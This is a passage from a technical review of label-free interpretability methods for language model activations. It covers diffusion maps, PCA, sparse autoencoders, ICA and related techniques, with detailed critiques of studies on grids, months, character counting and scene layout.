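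This graft improved accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points on MATH-87, the 87 problems they had used to find the layers. It also helped on problems they hadn't used for that purpose. The gains were 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points on AIME 2025, two harder sets from a mathematics competition. On 413 further problems from the same source as MATH-87, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of the six models and fell by 1.0 point in the sixth.

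The grafted models also still solved 91.9% of the problems they could solve before grafting, compared with 82.2% for grafts of the same width that didn't overlap the chosen layers. In all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the chosen layers did better than the average of the other positions. That average is easy to beat, however. In another experiment, on a medical model, grafts in the earliest layers reduced accuracy, and grafts in the last eight layers sharply reduced accuracy on medical questions. A window in the middle of the network is harder to beat, and in one of the six models it was the same as the chosen region.

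Two other comparisons are more informative about the diffusion map. Lee, Yu and colleagues also chose layers by the change in their weights, and by the change in their CKA scores before a diffusion map was applied. The layers chosen with the map gave higher average accuracy than both alternatives in all 18 cases. The map seems to capture something that the simpler measures miss, although the 18 cases aren't independent, because they come from only six sets of models.

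The medical experiment shows that layers can transfer an ability to another model without being essential to the model they came from. The researchers used the map to choose six layers in a version of Llama specialised in medicine, and copied them into its general-purpose parent. The parent's accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. But when they replaced those layers in the medical model with the parent's, the medical model's accuracy didn't fall.

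They also followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through its reasoning training. The change in the map across layers 8 to 14 correlated with accuracy on the three benchmarks at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training will usually be correlated, so the comparison with other layers matters more. The chosen region correlated more strongly with accuracy than all 13 spans that didn't overlap it, but on AIME 2025 the margin was only 0.96 against 0.92.

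The choice of inputs greatly affected the result. When the researchers chose the layers with AIME problems instead of MATH-87, the new regions overlapped the old ones in only two of six models for AIME 2024 and in none for AIME 2025. They then compared each choice with three random grafts of the same width, using the same problems for selection and testing. The chosen layers beat the random average in five models with MATH-87, three with AIME 2024, and only one with AIME 2025. The number expected by chance is three. Regions chosen with Wikipedia text or random words also gave less consistent gains.

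Lee, Yu and colleagues suggest that the map works best with problems the models can mostly solve, but the three sets of problems also differ in size and content. They also chose the threshold for selecting layers. For five models, they selected layers whose movement was at least 70% of the maximum. In the Llama model, this threshold selected 15 of 32 layers, so they raised it to 85%, which selected eight.

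## Experiments in which the structure is known beforehand

When a map of activations from ordinary prompts doesn't show what the researcher expected, either the method or the expectation could be wrong. A few experiments avoid this ambiguity by building a known structure into the input or by working out from theory what shape the activations should have. Most of these studies used PCA, but their results also indicate what would have come first in a diffusion map.

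### A grid of unrelated words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a text by repeatedly moving from one word to a randomly chosen neighbour, and gave it to Llama 3.1 8B. The words' usual meanings don't indicate which words are neighbours, so the model has to learn this from the text to predict a valid next word.

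The researchers averaged each word's recent activations at layer 26 and applied PCA to the 16 averages. As the text grew longer, the averages plotted on the first two components came to look like the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the plot showed a ring.

To measure the match, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

*E(H)* = Σ *A<sub>ij</sub>* ‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*‖²,

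where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the average activation for word *i*, *H* is the matrix of all these averages, and *A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. Laplacian eigenmaps minimise the same quantity, with a kernel in place of the known links. On the earlier ring of twelve points, a pattern of length 1 that makes one wave round the ring has an energy of 0.27, counting each link once. With two waves the energy is 1, and a pattern that alternates from point to point has the maximum, 4. Low-energy patterns are therefore the slow patterns of the random walk. Using the two lowest ones, apart from the constant, as coordinates is called a spectral embedding.

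A theorem in the paper connects this to PCA. Any matrix *H* is a sum of patterns *u<sub>k</sub>* over the words, each with a strength *σ<sub>k</sub>*, and its energy is

*E(H)* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *σ<sub>k</sub>*² *E(u<sub>k</sub>)*.

Suppose each strength has a fixed minimum, so that the activations can't all collapse to one point. The arrangement with the least total energy then gives the greatest strength to the pattern with the lowest energy, the next greatest to the next lowest, and so on. The constant pattern comes first, but PCA removes it by subtracting the mean, so the first two principal components are exactly the spectral embedding.

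The theorem doesn't prove that a language model minimises this energy. But the measured components were close to its prediction, with cosine similarities of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice. The energy also reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise.

Another test replaced the unrelated words with the days of the week, arranged on a ring in the wrong order. The first two components still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet with enough text, the model's predictions followed the new ring, so an analysis of only the first two components would have missed the order that matched the predictions.

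### Whether the model uses the grid

Park and colleagues also changed the activations. They took the activation for the last word and gave its first two components the values typical of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%. The components evidently influence the prediction but don't fully determine it.

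Andy Arditi offers a simpler account in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). An induction circuit uses two kinds of attention head to repeat earlier sequences. Previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next, and induction heads use this information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. If "bird" has followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so this copying yields legal moves without any map of the graph.

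Arditi tested the idea by switching off attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 of them:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | broken up |
| 32 other heads at random | about 0.85 | – |

So the grid can survive while the model does badly at the task.

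Arditi also produced a grid from random numbers by giving each of the 16 words a random vector with 4,096 entries, then adding the average of its neighbours' vectors. A previous-token head adds roughly this average over many steps of the walk. PCA of the 16 resulting vectors shows a clear grid.

The ring of twelve points shows why this works. Averaging over neighbours is one step of the random walk, so the mixing multiplies each pattern by 1 + *λ*, where *λ* is the pattern's eigenvalue. Random vectors this long are nearly perpendicular, so every pattern starts with about the same variance. After mixing, the variances are proportional to (1 + *λ*)², which is 3.48 for each one-wave pattern, 2.25 for each two-wave pattern and 0 for the alternating one. The first two components then hold about half of the variance and put the points on a circle. PCA finds the graph's leading diffusion coordinates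 because the mixing has already applied one step of diffusion.

Arditi acknowledges that this account does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, argue that the model uses both copying and a representation of the graph. They mixed stretches of text from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the two were mixed equally, PCA showed their structures in perpendicular subspaces. The researchers would expect copying to blend them. They then steered the model with the difference between its average activations for the two graphs. This recovered 45% of the gap in its preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours, while control vectors had almost no effect.

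The steering result is good evidence that the model carries a usable signal about which graph it is reading. The evidence that it has a map of that graph is weaker. In the ring experiment, the normalised Dirichlet energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew, but it should have fallen if the map was improving. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also transplanted the last token's activation from one text into another, and found that the model then favoured links the receiving text had never contained. But the source text had probably contained them, so copying could also explain this result.

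*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model could use the map. The map formed about equally well whether the walk appeared in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The models reliably chose legal words when the walk was in the reply and they could simply continue it, but they struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer.

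In a second task, the models had to infer a rule from examples, such as "go two squares down", and apply it to a new word. They were right about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the maps are largely "inert". However, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models do use such maps after seeing several complete demonstrations, each with its own walk and solved examples.

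A diffusion map of the 16 averages would probably have shown the same grid as PCA and revealed no more than PCA did about how little the models use that grid elsewhere.

### Why the months form a circle

The grid came from the prompt, but models learn some shapes during training. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle of months from how often words occur together.

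They start with word embeddings such as word2vec, simple models that learn one vector per word from these frequencies alone. Let *P<sub>ij</sub>* be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and let *P<sub>i</sub>* and *P<sub>j</sub>* be their separate probabilities. Such models learn the leading eigenvectors of

*M<sub>ij</sub>* = (*P<sub>ij</sub>* − *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*) / ½(*P<sub>ij</sub>* + *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*),

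which is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Coordinate *k* of a word's vector is its entry in eigenvector *k*, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue (ignoring its sign).

Now assume that for two months, *M<sub>ij</sub>* depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Then *M<sub>ij</sub>* = *C(i − j)*, counting round from December to January, and *C(r)* = *C(−r)*. Each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, which mathematicians call a circulant matrix. To find its eigenvectors, try a wave that goes round the year *k* times, cos(30°*kj*), and write *r* for *i* − *j*:

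Σ<sub>j</sub> *C(i − j)* cos(30°*kj*) = Σ<sub>r</sub> *C(r)* cos(30°*k*(*i* − *r*)) = [Σ<sub>r</sub> *C(r)* cos(30°*kr*)] cos(30°*ki*).

The last step expands the cosine of a difference. The sine terms cancel because *C* is the same in both directions. The wave comes back multiplied by the number in square brackets, which is therefore its eigenvalue, *λ<sub>k</sub>*. As on the ring of twelve points, sines give the same one. The months therefore have the coordinates

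√*λ*<sub>1</sub> cos(30°*i*), √*λ*<sub>1</sub> sin(30°*i*), √*λ*<sub>2</sub> cos(60°*i*), √*λ*<sub>2</sub> sin(60°*i*), …

up to a constant scale. If *λ*<sub>1</sub> is the largest eigenvalue after the constant pattern, the first two components form a circle.

In an invented example, *C* is 1 for a month with itself and is multiplied by 0.72 for each month of separation. The eigenvalues are 2.02 for one wave around the year, 0.52 for two and 0.36 for three. After PCA subtracts the mean, the one-wave pair, which forms the circle, accounts for 60% of the variance, and the two-wave pair accounts for another 15%.

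Karkada and colleagues found that months in Wikipedia follow this pattern of co-occurrence fairly closely, and that the predicted shapes match both word embeddings and the internal activations of a large language model. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve with ripples. For the American states, the leading components vary slowly across the map.

Even after all co-occurrences between one month and another were deleted from the data, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still had the months in the right circular order. (May was left out because it is also a verb.) The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and thousands of such words together indicate each month's position in the year. Numbers such as "one" and "two", which have no season, could not restore the circle.

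PCA is enough here because training has already arranged the months along sines and cosines, the coordinates a diffusion map would compute for a circle. A diffusion map therefore adds little. This is consistent with Bongartz's trial on Gemma, where PCA showed the circle of months in earlier layers than the diffusion map did. But the theory strictly covers only word embeddings. Language models also adapt to context, and the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

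We also can't infer much from a clean circle about how a model computes. Word embeddings produce the same shape without attention or layers, so the circle alone isn't evidence of a special mechanism for calendar arithmetic.

The theory also complicates the weekday experiment. It predicts that the ordinary week has a two-wave pattern in its third and fourth components, even if nobody supplies a new ring. In that pattern, each day is 103° round the circle from the day before, so days three apart end up next to each other. A new ring that linked Monday to Thursday, Thursday to Sunday and so on would look the same. Park and colleagues have some evidence that their pattern was not just a harmonic, because the Dirichlet energy in those two components fell as the text grew, which would not happen with a fixed harmonic of the week. But a researcher who routinely discards harmonics from a diffusion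 map could discard a real new ring of this kind.

### Object positions hidden behind colour and shape

In the next study, the models' activations contained a map of the scene, but it was far from the leading axes. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Haoming Wang and Wei Gao generated 1,000 simple scenes with coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders in random positions, and showed each one as a short video to two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. For each object, they averaged the activations for the image patches it covered.

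They then measured what share of the activations' total squared size lay in the directions for each property. At layer 17 of Qwen, the share was 11.86% for colour, 0.88% for shape and 0.085% for position, so colour's share was about 140 times position's. In InternVL, it was about 23 times position's.

PCA would probably rank colour well above position, while a diffusion map might start with shape. Wang and Gao predicted each object's properties from its five nearest neighbours in activation space, and got the shape right essentially every time but the colour only 51% of the time. A graph of nearest neighbours would therefore have mostly linked cubes to cubes and spheres to spheres, leaving few links for the random walk to cross between shapes. The two methods could put different properties first, and neither would be likely to start with the layout of the scene.

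To recover the layout, they assumed that an activation is the sum of an identity part, a position part, and noise. They averaged the activations for each kind of object, such as the red cube, over many scenes. Because the positions were random, the position part averaged out and left the identity part. They removed the main directions of these averages from every activation and ran PCA on the remainder. In the middle layers, the result resembled the actual arrangement of the objects.

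The procedure works only if the experimenter knows which patches belong to which object, knows that identity should be removed, and can place the objects at random. In photographs of kitchens, kettles are usually on worktops, so averaging over kettles would also remove some of the information about their position.

The theory resembles the theorem about the grid of words. Wang and Gao link objects with a Gaussian kernel on their true positions, and prove that activations with the lowest Dirichlet energy, given minimum strengths, have the Laplacian eigenmaps of this graph as their principal components. With many objects spread evenly through a cube, the first three components become cosines of the three coordinates. This describes an ideal representation, which the models only approximate. In the synthetic scenes, every object rests on the floor, so the test mostly concerned a two-dimensional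 floor plan.

Wang and Gao also tried to show that colour interferes with the models' answers. They asked questions such as which of two objects was closer to the magenta cube, then changed the scene and asked again. Swapping the objects' colours changed 41.0% of Qwen's answers, nearly as many as scrambling their positions did (48.6%). They argue that a model with a reliable map would have kept its answers when only the colours changed.

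But the questions identify objects by colour. After the swap, "the magenta cube" may be a different cube, or there may be no magenta cube at all, so a perfect model would often have to change its answer. The 41.0% is therefore poor evidence that colour overrides position. Answers to questions about left, right, front and behind rarely changed, 3.5% of the time for colours and 7.3% for positions, which suggests that Qwen made little use of the layout in those questions.

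Their steering experiment has a similar gap, because the result concerns a probe's output and not the model's answers. They shifted activations along the direction that the probe used to read an object's position, and the probe's reading moved the right way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for a control direction.

Training gives better evidence that such a map is useful. They trained both models for 500 more steps with a penalty on the Dirichlet energy, after removing identity. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning with real videos, Qwen scored 35.6% with the penalty and 29.3% after the same training without it, while InternVL scored 42.4% and 36.7%. The scores with the penalty are the best from several penalty strengths, and the strongest penalty made both models score lower than they did without one. Still, the gains suggest that a clearer map can help a model even if the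 original model hardly relied on its map.

### Counting characters in a line

The clearest example of a curved structure that a model uses comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku first published in October 2025. Many documents have lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will end, the model must track how many characters the line has so far, although its input consists of tokens of varying length.

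A linear probe after layer 1 predicted this count with an *R*² of 0.985, even though the model stores the count along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve through those six dimensions.

A curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable using vectors of similar length, whereas a straight line would need an enormous range of lengths. The model can also rotate a curve. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to align it, with a small offset, with the curve for the line's total width, and these heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full.

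Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions worse mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line.

The researchers found the curve through individual features, not by looking at its shape. They first tried probes and interventions, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used a dictionary of ten million features, learned without labels by a relative of the SAE, and traced which features led the model to predict a line break in one example. One of these was active at around 35–55 characters and another at around 45–65. The researchers searched for similar features and found ten with overlapping ranges. This suggested that the features were pieces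 of one continuous curve, and they averaged the activations by character count only after that.

A diffusion map could improve on PCA at that last stage. The 150 averages lie along a single curve, so the first diffusion coordinate should put the counts in order, whereas PCA needs six components to describe the averages. But the later coordinates would mostly be harmonics of the first, and computing the averages already requires knowing the count. In a map of individual layer-2 activations, the nearest neighbours might share a word instead of a count.

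Gurnee and colleagues show that ripples like those in the curve appear whenever many points on a line or circle, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. As with the months, the leading patterns are waves, and keeping only a few of them leaves ripples.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, using text with lines of up to 150 characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, three components explained 97.1% of the variance among the averages. The curve was much weaker in GPT-2, where three components explained 78.8%, and the GPT-2 family was also poor at predicting line breaks.

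T-Tech also measured how the curve turns in its first two components, and estimated that a full turn takes about 155 positions in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models they tested. They point out that this is close to the length of the lines. Any smooth curve tends to make about one broad sweep in its first two components over whatever range the data cover, so lines of 80 characters might well have given a period of about 80. The figure therefore probably reflects the dataset more than a period intrinsic to the models.

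### When the dominant structure is the wanted one

The results of these experiments depend heavily on averaging. If a researcher averages *m* activations that share a value of the wanted variable, and everything else varies independently, the variance from other sources shrinks by a factor of *m*. Park and colleagues averaged roughly 50 activations per word. In the scenes, position made up only 0.085% of the activations' squared size. A researcher might have to average about 1,200 objects at the same spot, in varied colours and shapes, before position made up half of the average's squared size. With enough averaging, almost any variable can become dominant, but the researcher must first know which activations share a value of it.

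The choice of prompts can also limit what varies. In the random walks, hardly anything varied except the current word and its recent neighbours, and the studies of months compared twelve words that differ mainly in their place in the year. A leading axis is likely to match the variable of interest if the inputs vary in little else, or if the model represents that variable on a large scale. The experimenter controls only the inputs, and the model can represent an old structure on a larger scale than the one that now guides its predictions, as it did with the weekdays.

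Some kinds of averaging don't require choosing a concept first. Every text comes with its words and their positions, so a researcher could average the activations for each word or position, or subtract those averages, and then compute a diffusion map of the result. This could remove a large nuisance factor without anyone having to guess what structure it hides. But subtracting each word's average within the walk would have destroyed the grid of words, because the grid was in those averages.

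## Comparisons and interventions: other label-free methods

Subtracting averages is a crude way to separate the factors that an activation mixes together. Several other methods try to separate them directly, also without labels. Each relies on an assumption about how networks arrange their activations rather than on a chosen concept, and most have been used on language models for longer than diffusion maps have.

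### Curved structures inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one dictionary. A circle of weekdays isn't a direction, but an SAE that rebuilds activations accurately must still represent the circle somehow. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways this can happen:

- In *capture*, a small, fixed group of directions spans the space that contains the shape, and the SAE uses the same group for every point on it.
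- In *shattering*, each direction responds to its own patch of the shape, for example one direction per weekday.
- In *dilution*, many directions respond to overlapping patches, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of *tiling*, a term from neuroscience. Some cells in a rat's brain each fire when the rat is in a particular part of a room, and together these parts cover the floor.

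According to a theorem in the paper, capture follows if the shape lies in a *k*-dimensional space spanned by *k* directions in the dictionary, the SAE rebuilds the shape accurately, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above 1/(2*k* − 1). This limit is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a curve that needs six dimensions, like the one for counting characters. The theorem assumes that the right directions are already in the dictionary. It also covers an idealised procedure for choosing the strengths, not a trained encoder, so it doesn't show whether training leads to capture.

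The researchers built 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and Swiss rolls, and placed each in its own randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every artificial activation was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 directions and varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the shapes best with around four active directions. They shattered the shapes with fewer and diluted them with many more.

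They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 directions. For each known shape, such as the circle of days, they added SAE directions one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group explained. This amount levelled off only when the number of directions was well beyond the dimension of the space containing the shape, which indicates dilution. Some extra directions are unavoidable because SAE strengths can't be negative. Two directions with non-negative strengths reach only the wedge between them, so covering a circle centred on the origin takes at least three.

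Individual SAE features can therefore have sensible but incomplete names. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the study by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, shows a temperature curve with a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features for the decade and others for the last digit, which fire every ten years. Someone reading these features one by one might not suspect that together they represent a continuous variable.

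### Grouping features by when they fire

If a shape is spread over many features, a researcher has to find the group. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. They record only whether each feature is on (*s<sub>i</sub>* = 1) or off (*s<sub>i</sub>* = −1), and fit the probability of each pattern as

*p(s)* ∝ exp(Σ<sub>i<j</sub> *J<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>i</sub> s<sub>j</sub>* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *h<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>*).

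Here *h<sub>i</sub>* accounts for how often feature *i* fires overall. With all other features held fixed, the coupling *J<sub>ij</sub>* is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A clustering algorithm then groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

Counting exclusion as a link is clever because exclusion barely changes the ordinary correlation between features. Suppose one text in a hundred mentions a month, and exactly one of 12 month features fires when it does. Each feature then fires with probability 1/1,200. No two of them ever fire together, but the correlation between any two is only −1/1,199, or about −0.0008. Exclusion is also hard to detect in a small sample. Two independent features this rare would fire together about 0.7 times in a million texts, so a count of zero would be only weak evidence of exclusion.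 In ten million texts they would fire together about seven times, so a count of zero would be strong evidence.

The test on Llama used nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does. Correlation and the angle between the features' directions both failed to separate them. The test was small, though, and the researchers had used labels to pick the features.

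When run without labels on one SAE, the full procedure found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. People hope to make this kind of discovery with diffusion maps. But the researchers argue that dilution, the condition they found in real SAEs, doesn't produce well-defined groups of couplings. They therefore add a check that each group's activity is low-dimensional, and call the whole procedure a workaround.

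They also explain why they group features instead of data points. Suppose each activation is the sum of a point on a circle of radius 1 and a point on a circle of radius 3, in perpendicular planes. Every activation is then at least 3 away from the first circle, so no collection of data points traces that circle by itself. The data points trace a torus, the combined shape, and interpolating between them can't recover the first circle. A diffusion map could still recover a point's position on that circle, because some of its eigenvectors depend on one circle alone, though these may come late in the order.

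### Regions and subspaces

*From Directions to Regions* assumes that activations fall into many regions, each shaped like a flattened Gaussian cloud. In a mixture of factor analysers, an activation from region *k* is

*x* = *μ<sub>k</sub>* + *W<sub>k</sub>z* + noise,

where *μ<sub>k</sub>* is the region's centre, the columns of *W<sub>k</sub>* are its main directions and *z* gives the position within it. The researchers fitted up to 32,000 regions with ten directions each to 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and from Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions cover a theme, such as film genres, and others a single word in different contexts. A curved structure can extend over several neighbouring regions, much as a polygon approximates a circle.

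The comparison uses the MIB benchmark, which tests whether a method can isolate a variable inside a model and change the model's behaviour by changing that variable. Three of the four tasks concern the continent, language and country of a place, and the fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The last two columns of the table show supervised methods, one that learns which coordinates to select and one that learns a subspace.

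| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Factor analysers | Supervised mask | Supervised subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
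| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The factor analysers beat both PCA and the SAEs in seven of the eight rows. However, the benchmark uses labels at the end to train a mask that selects which SAE features or factor-analyser components to use. The scores therefore show that the methods produce useful components, but are weaker evidence that anyone could have found the right ones without labels.

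With only the regions' centres, Gemma's scores for continent, language and country stayed about the same, but its score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. The geographical variables apparently depend on which region an activation is in, while answer position depends on where it lies within the region. A diffusion map tends to put well-separated groups first, so it would probably have more trouble with answer position.

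The paper also reports that 96% of the average decomposition was interpretable, against 29% for SAEs. This comparison is less even. The factor analysers split each activation into two parts, and people judged the second part by comparing its nearest neighbours with its farthest points. An SAE splits each activation into many parts, and a language model judged each part by whether an existing description fitted the text.

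Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, assume that activation space divides into perpendicular subspaces, each holding one group of mutually exclusive features, such as those for the previous word, which can't be both "the" and "under". Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the space and splits it into blocks of coordinates so that each activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every block.

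A wrong split mixes groups within a block. Suppose the previous word has 100 possible values and the topic has 50. A block containing only the previous word has 100 distinct points, so nearly every activation has a close match. A block that mixes the previous word and topic can have up to 5,000 distinct points, so close matches are rarer. The method starts with small blocks and merges two whenever they still share too much information.

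They tested this on GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had established how the model does two tasks. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how the effect on the output was distributed over the subspaces. The coefficient is 0 if every subspace matters equally and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all the effect. The average was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for clusters of SAE features and 0.38 for the better of two PCA baselines. They regard anything above 0.6 as satisfactory. However, they chose the method's settings based on scores from these same tests. The averages also include versions of the coefficient adjusted for each subspace's size or variance, and without those adjustments the SAE clusters did better on two of the five tests.

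They also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B passages stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and asked it to complete the same claim. It could copy the passage or answer "Physics" from what it had learned in training. A 256-dimensional subspace affected only the learned answer, and a 64-dimensional one affected only the copied answer. Perpendicular subspaces with separate functions would be useful for diffusion maps, because distances computed in one would leave out the factors in the others.

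### Non-Gaussian directions and a kernel made from gradients

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that interesting directions have non-Gaussian distributions. Activations from many texts form roughly a bell curve along a random direction, but activations along a direction specific to, say, Turkish text should be near zero on almost all tokens and large on a few. ICA first whitens the data, then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

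*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Annotators gave usable labels to 142 of 150 randomly sampled components and were highly confident of 127. A second annotator tested those 127 labels with new prompts and found 121 supported and six partly supported. On SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), ICA predicted concepts from a few components about as well as public SAEs did, and better than PCA. It was also better than SAEs at removing one concept without disturbing others when only a small or moderate number of components were removed.

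In principle, ICA has an advantage over diffusion maps because whitening cancels the kind of stretching that can change a diffusion map's neighbours. The cancellation is only approximate in Liu and Han's version, because they first scale each activation to length 1. But ICA can find only straight directions, and no more of them than the activation has entries.

The closest relative of a diffusion map among these methods keeps the eigenvectors but changes the kernel. In Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, two inputs are similar if small changes to the network's weights would affect the outputs for both in the same way:

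*K(x, x′)* = Σ<sub>μ</sub> (∂*f(x)*/∂*W<sub>μ</sub>*) (∂*f(x′)*/∂*W<sub>μ</sub>*),

where *f* is an output and the sum runs over all the weights *W<sub>μ</sub>*. Each eigenvector gives one number to every input, as a diffusion coordinate does, and a weighted sum of kernel values extends it to new inputs. The assumption is that inputs with similar gradients share features. It ties similarity to what the model computes, which Euclidean distance between activations doesn't.

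Lin tried this on a small network that had learned to add numbers modulo 29. Other researchers had already worked out its algorithm, which uses waves in the two inputs and then waves in their sum. The eigenvalues dropped sharply twice, each time after a block of 56 eigenvectors. The first block almost entirely contained the 28 patterns for the first input, with an overlap of 27.54 out of 28, and the second contained those for the sum, with an overlap of 26.53. Random vectors scored about 1.8. The first block matched the first input's patterns before training began, so this match reflects the network's design. The second block's match with the sum developed during training and rose fastest around when the network began to generalise.

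On Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, the leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features of children's stories better than the same number of PCA components did.

### Learning the distribution, or describing it in words

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, avoid assuming any particular shape. They train a second network, a diffusion model like those behind many image generators, to turn random noise into realistic activations. Diffusion models have little in common with diffusion maps beyond the name. During training, the network receives real activations mixed with noise and learns to remove the noise. They assume that a large enough network with enough data, here a billion activations, will learn whatever structure there is.

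The result is a good imitation but not a list of axes. To get features, the researchers tested how well single neurons in the second network predict 113 yes-or-no concepts. The score is the probability that a neuron ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For Llama 8B, the second network's neurons averaged 0.87, compared with 0.76 for SAE features and 0.82 for Llama's own neurons. The researchers used labels to choose the best neuron for each concept, so the test measures whether a suitable neuron exists, not whether it can be found without labels.

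Natural-language autoencoders, a recent alternative, use text as the bottleneck. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. This assumes that ordinary language can convey what the activation contains. One advantage is that nobody has to name an axis afterwards. But a description could include a plausible false detail that doesn't affect the reconstruction, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the whole description is true. A set of descriptions also doesn't show whether the activations lie on a circle or a line.

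### Stating the shape first

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling, which Federico Tiblias and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes the other way and asks the researcher to commit to a hypothesis. For months, one hypothesis might be a circle, in which December and January are neighbours, and another a line, in which they are far apart. Each implies a distance *d(y<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>)* between any two labels. The method then looks for a linear projection *V* of the activations that makes

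Σ<sub>i<j</sub> (‖*V*(*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*)‖ − *d(y<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>)*)²

as small as possible, and the hypothesis with the smallest remaining error wins. Applied to dates and times, it found circles, lines and clusters, depending on the variable.

Fitting a linear projection to an arrangement chosen in advance answers a narrower question than a diffusion map, but the answer is easier to check because the researcher has already said what would count as failure. The projection has to be tested on prompts that weren't used to fit it. If there are fewer prompts than dimensions and no activation is a linear combination of the others, some linear projection will place the activations in any arrangement. With 420 prompts about weekdays and activations of 4,096 entries, a circle, a line and a random scatter could all fit perfectly.

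The two approaches could work in sequence. A diffusion map of one set of prompts might suggest a circle, and supervised scaling could then test whether a circle fits another set better than a line does.

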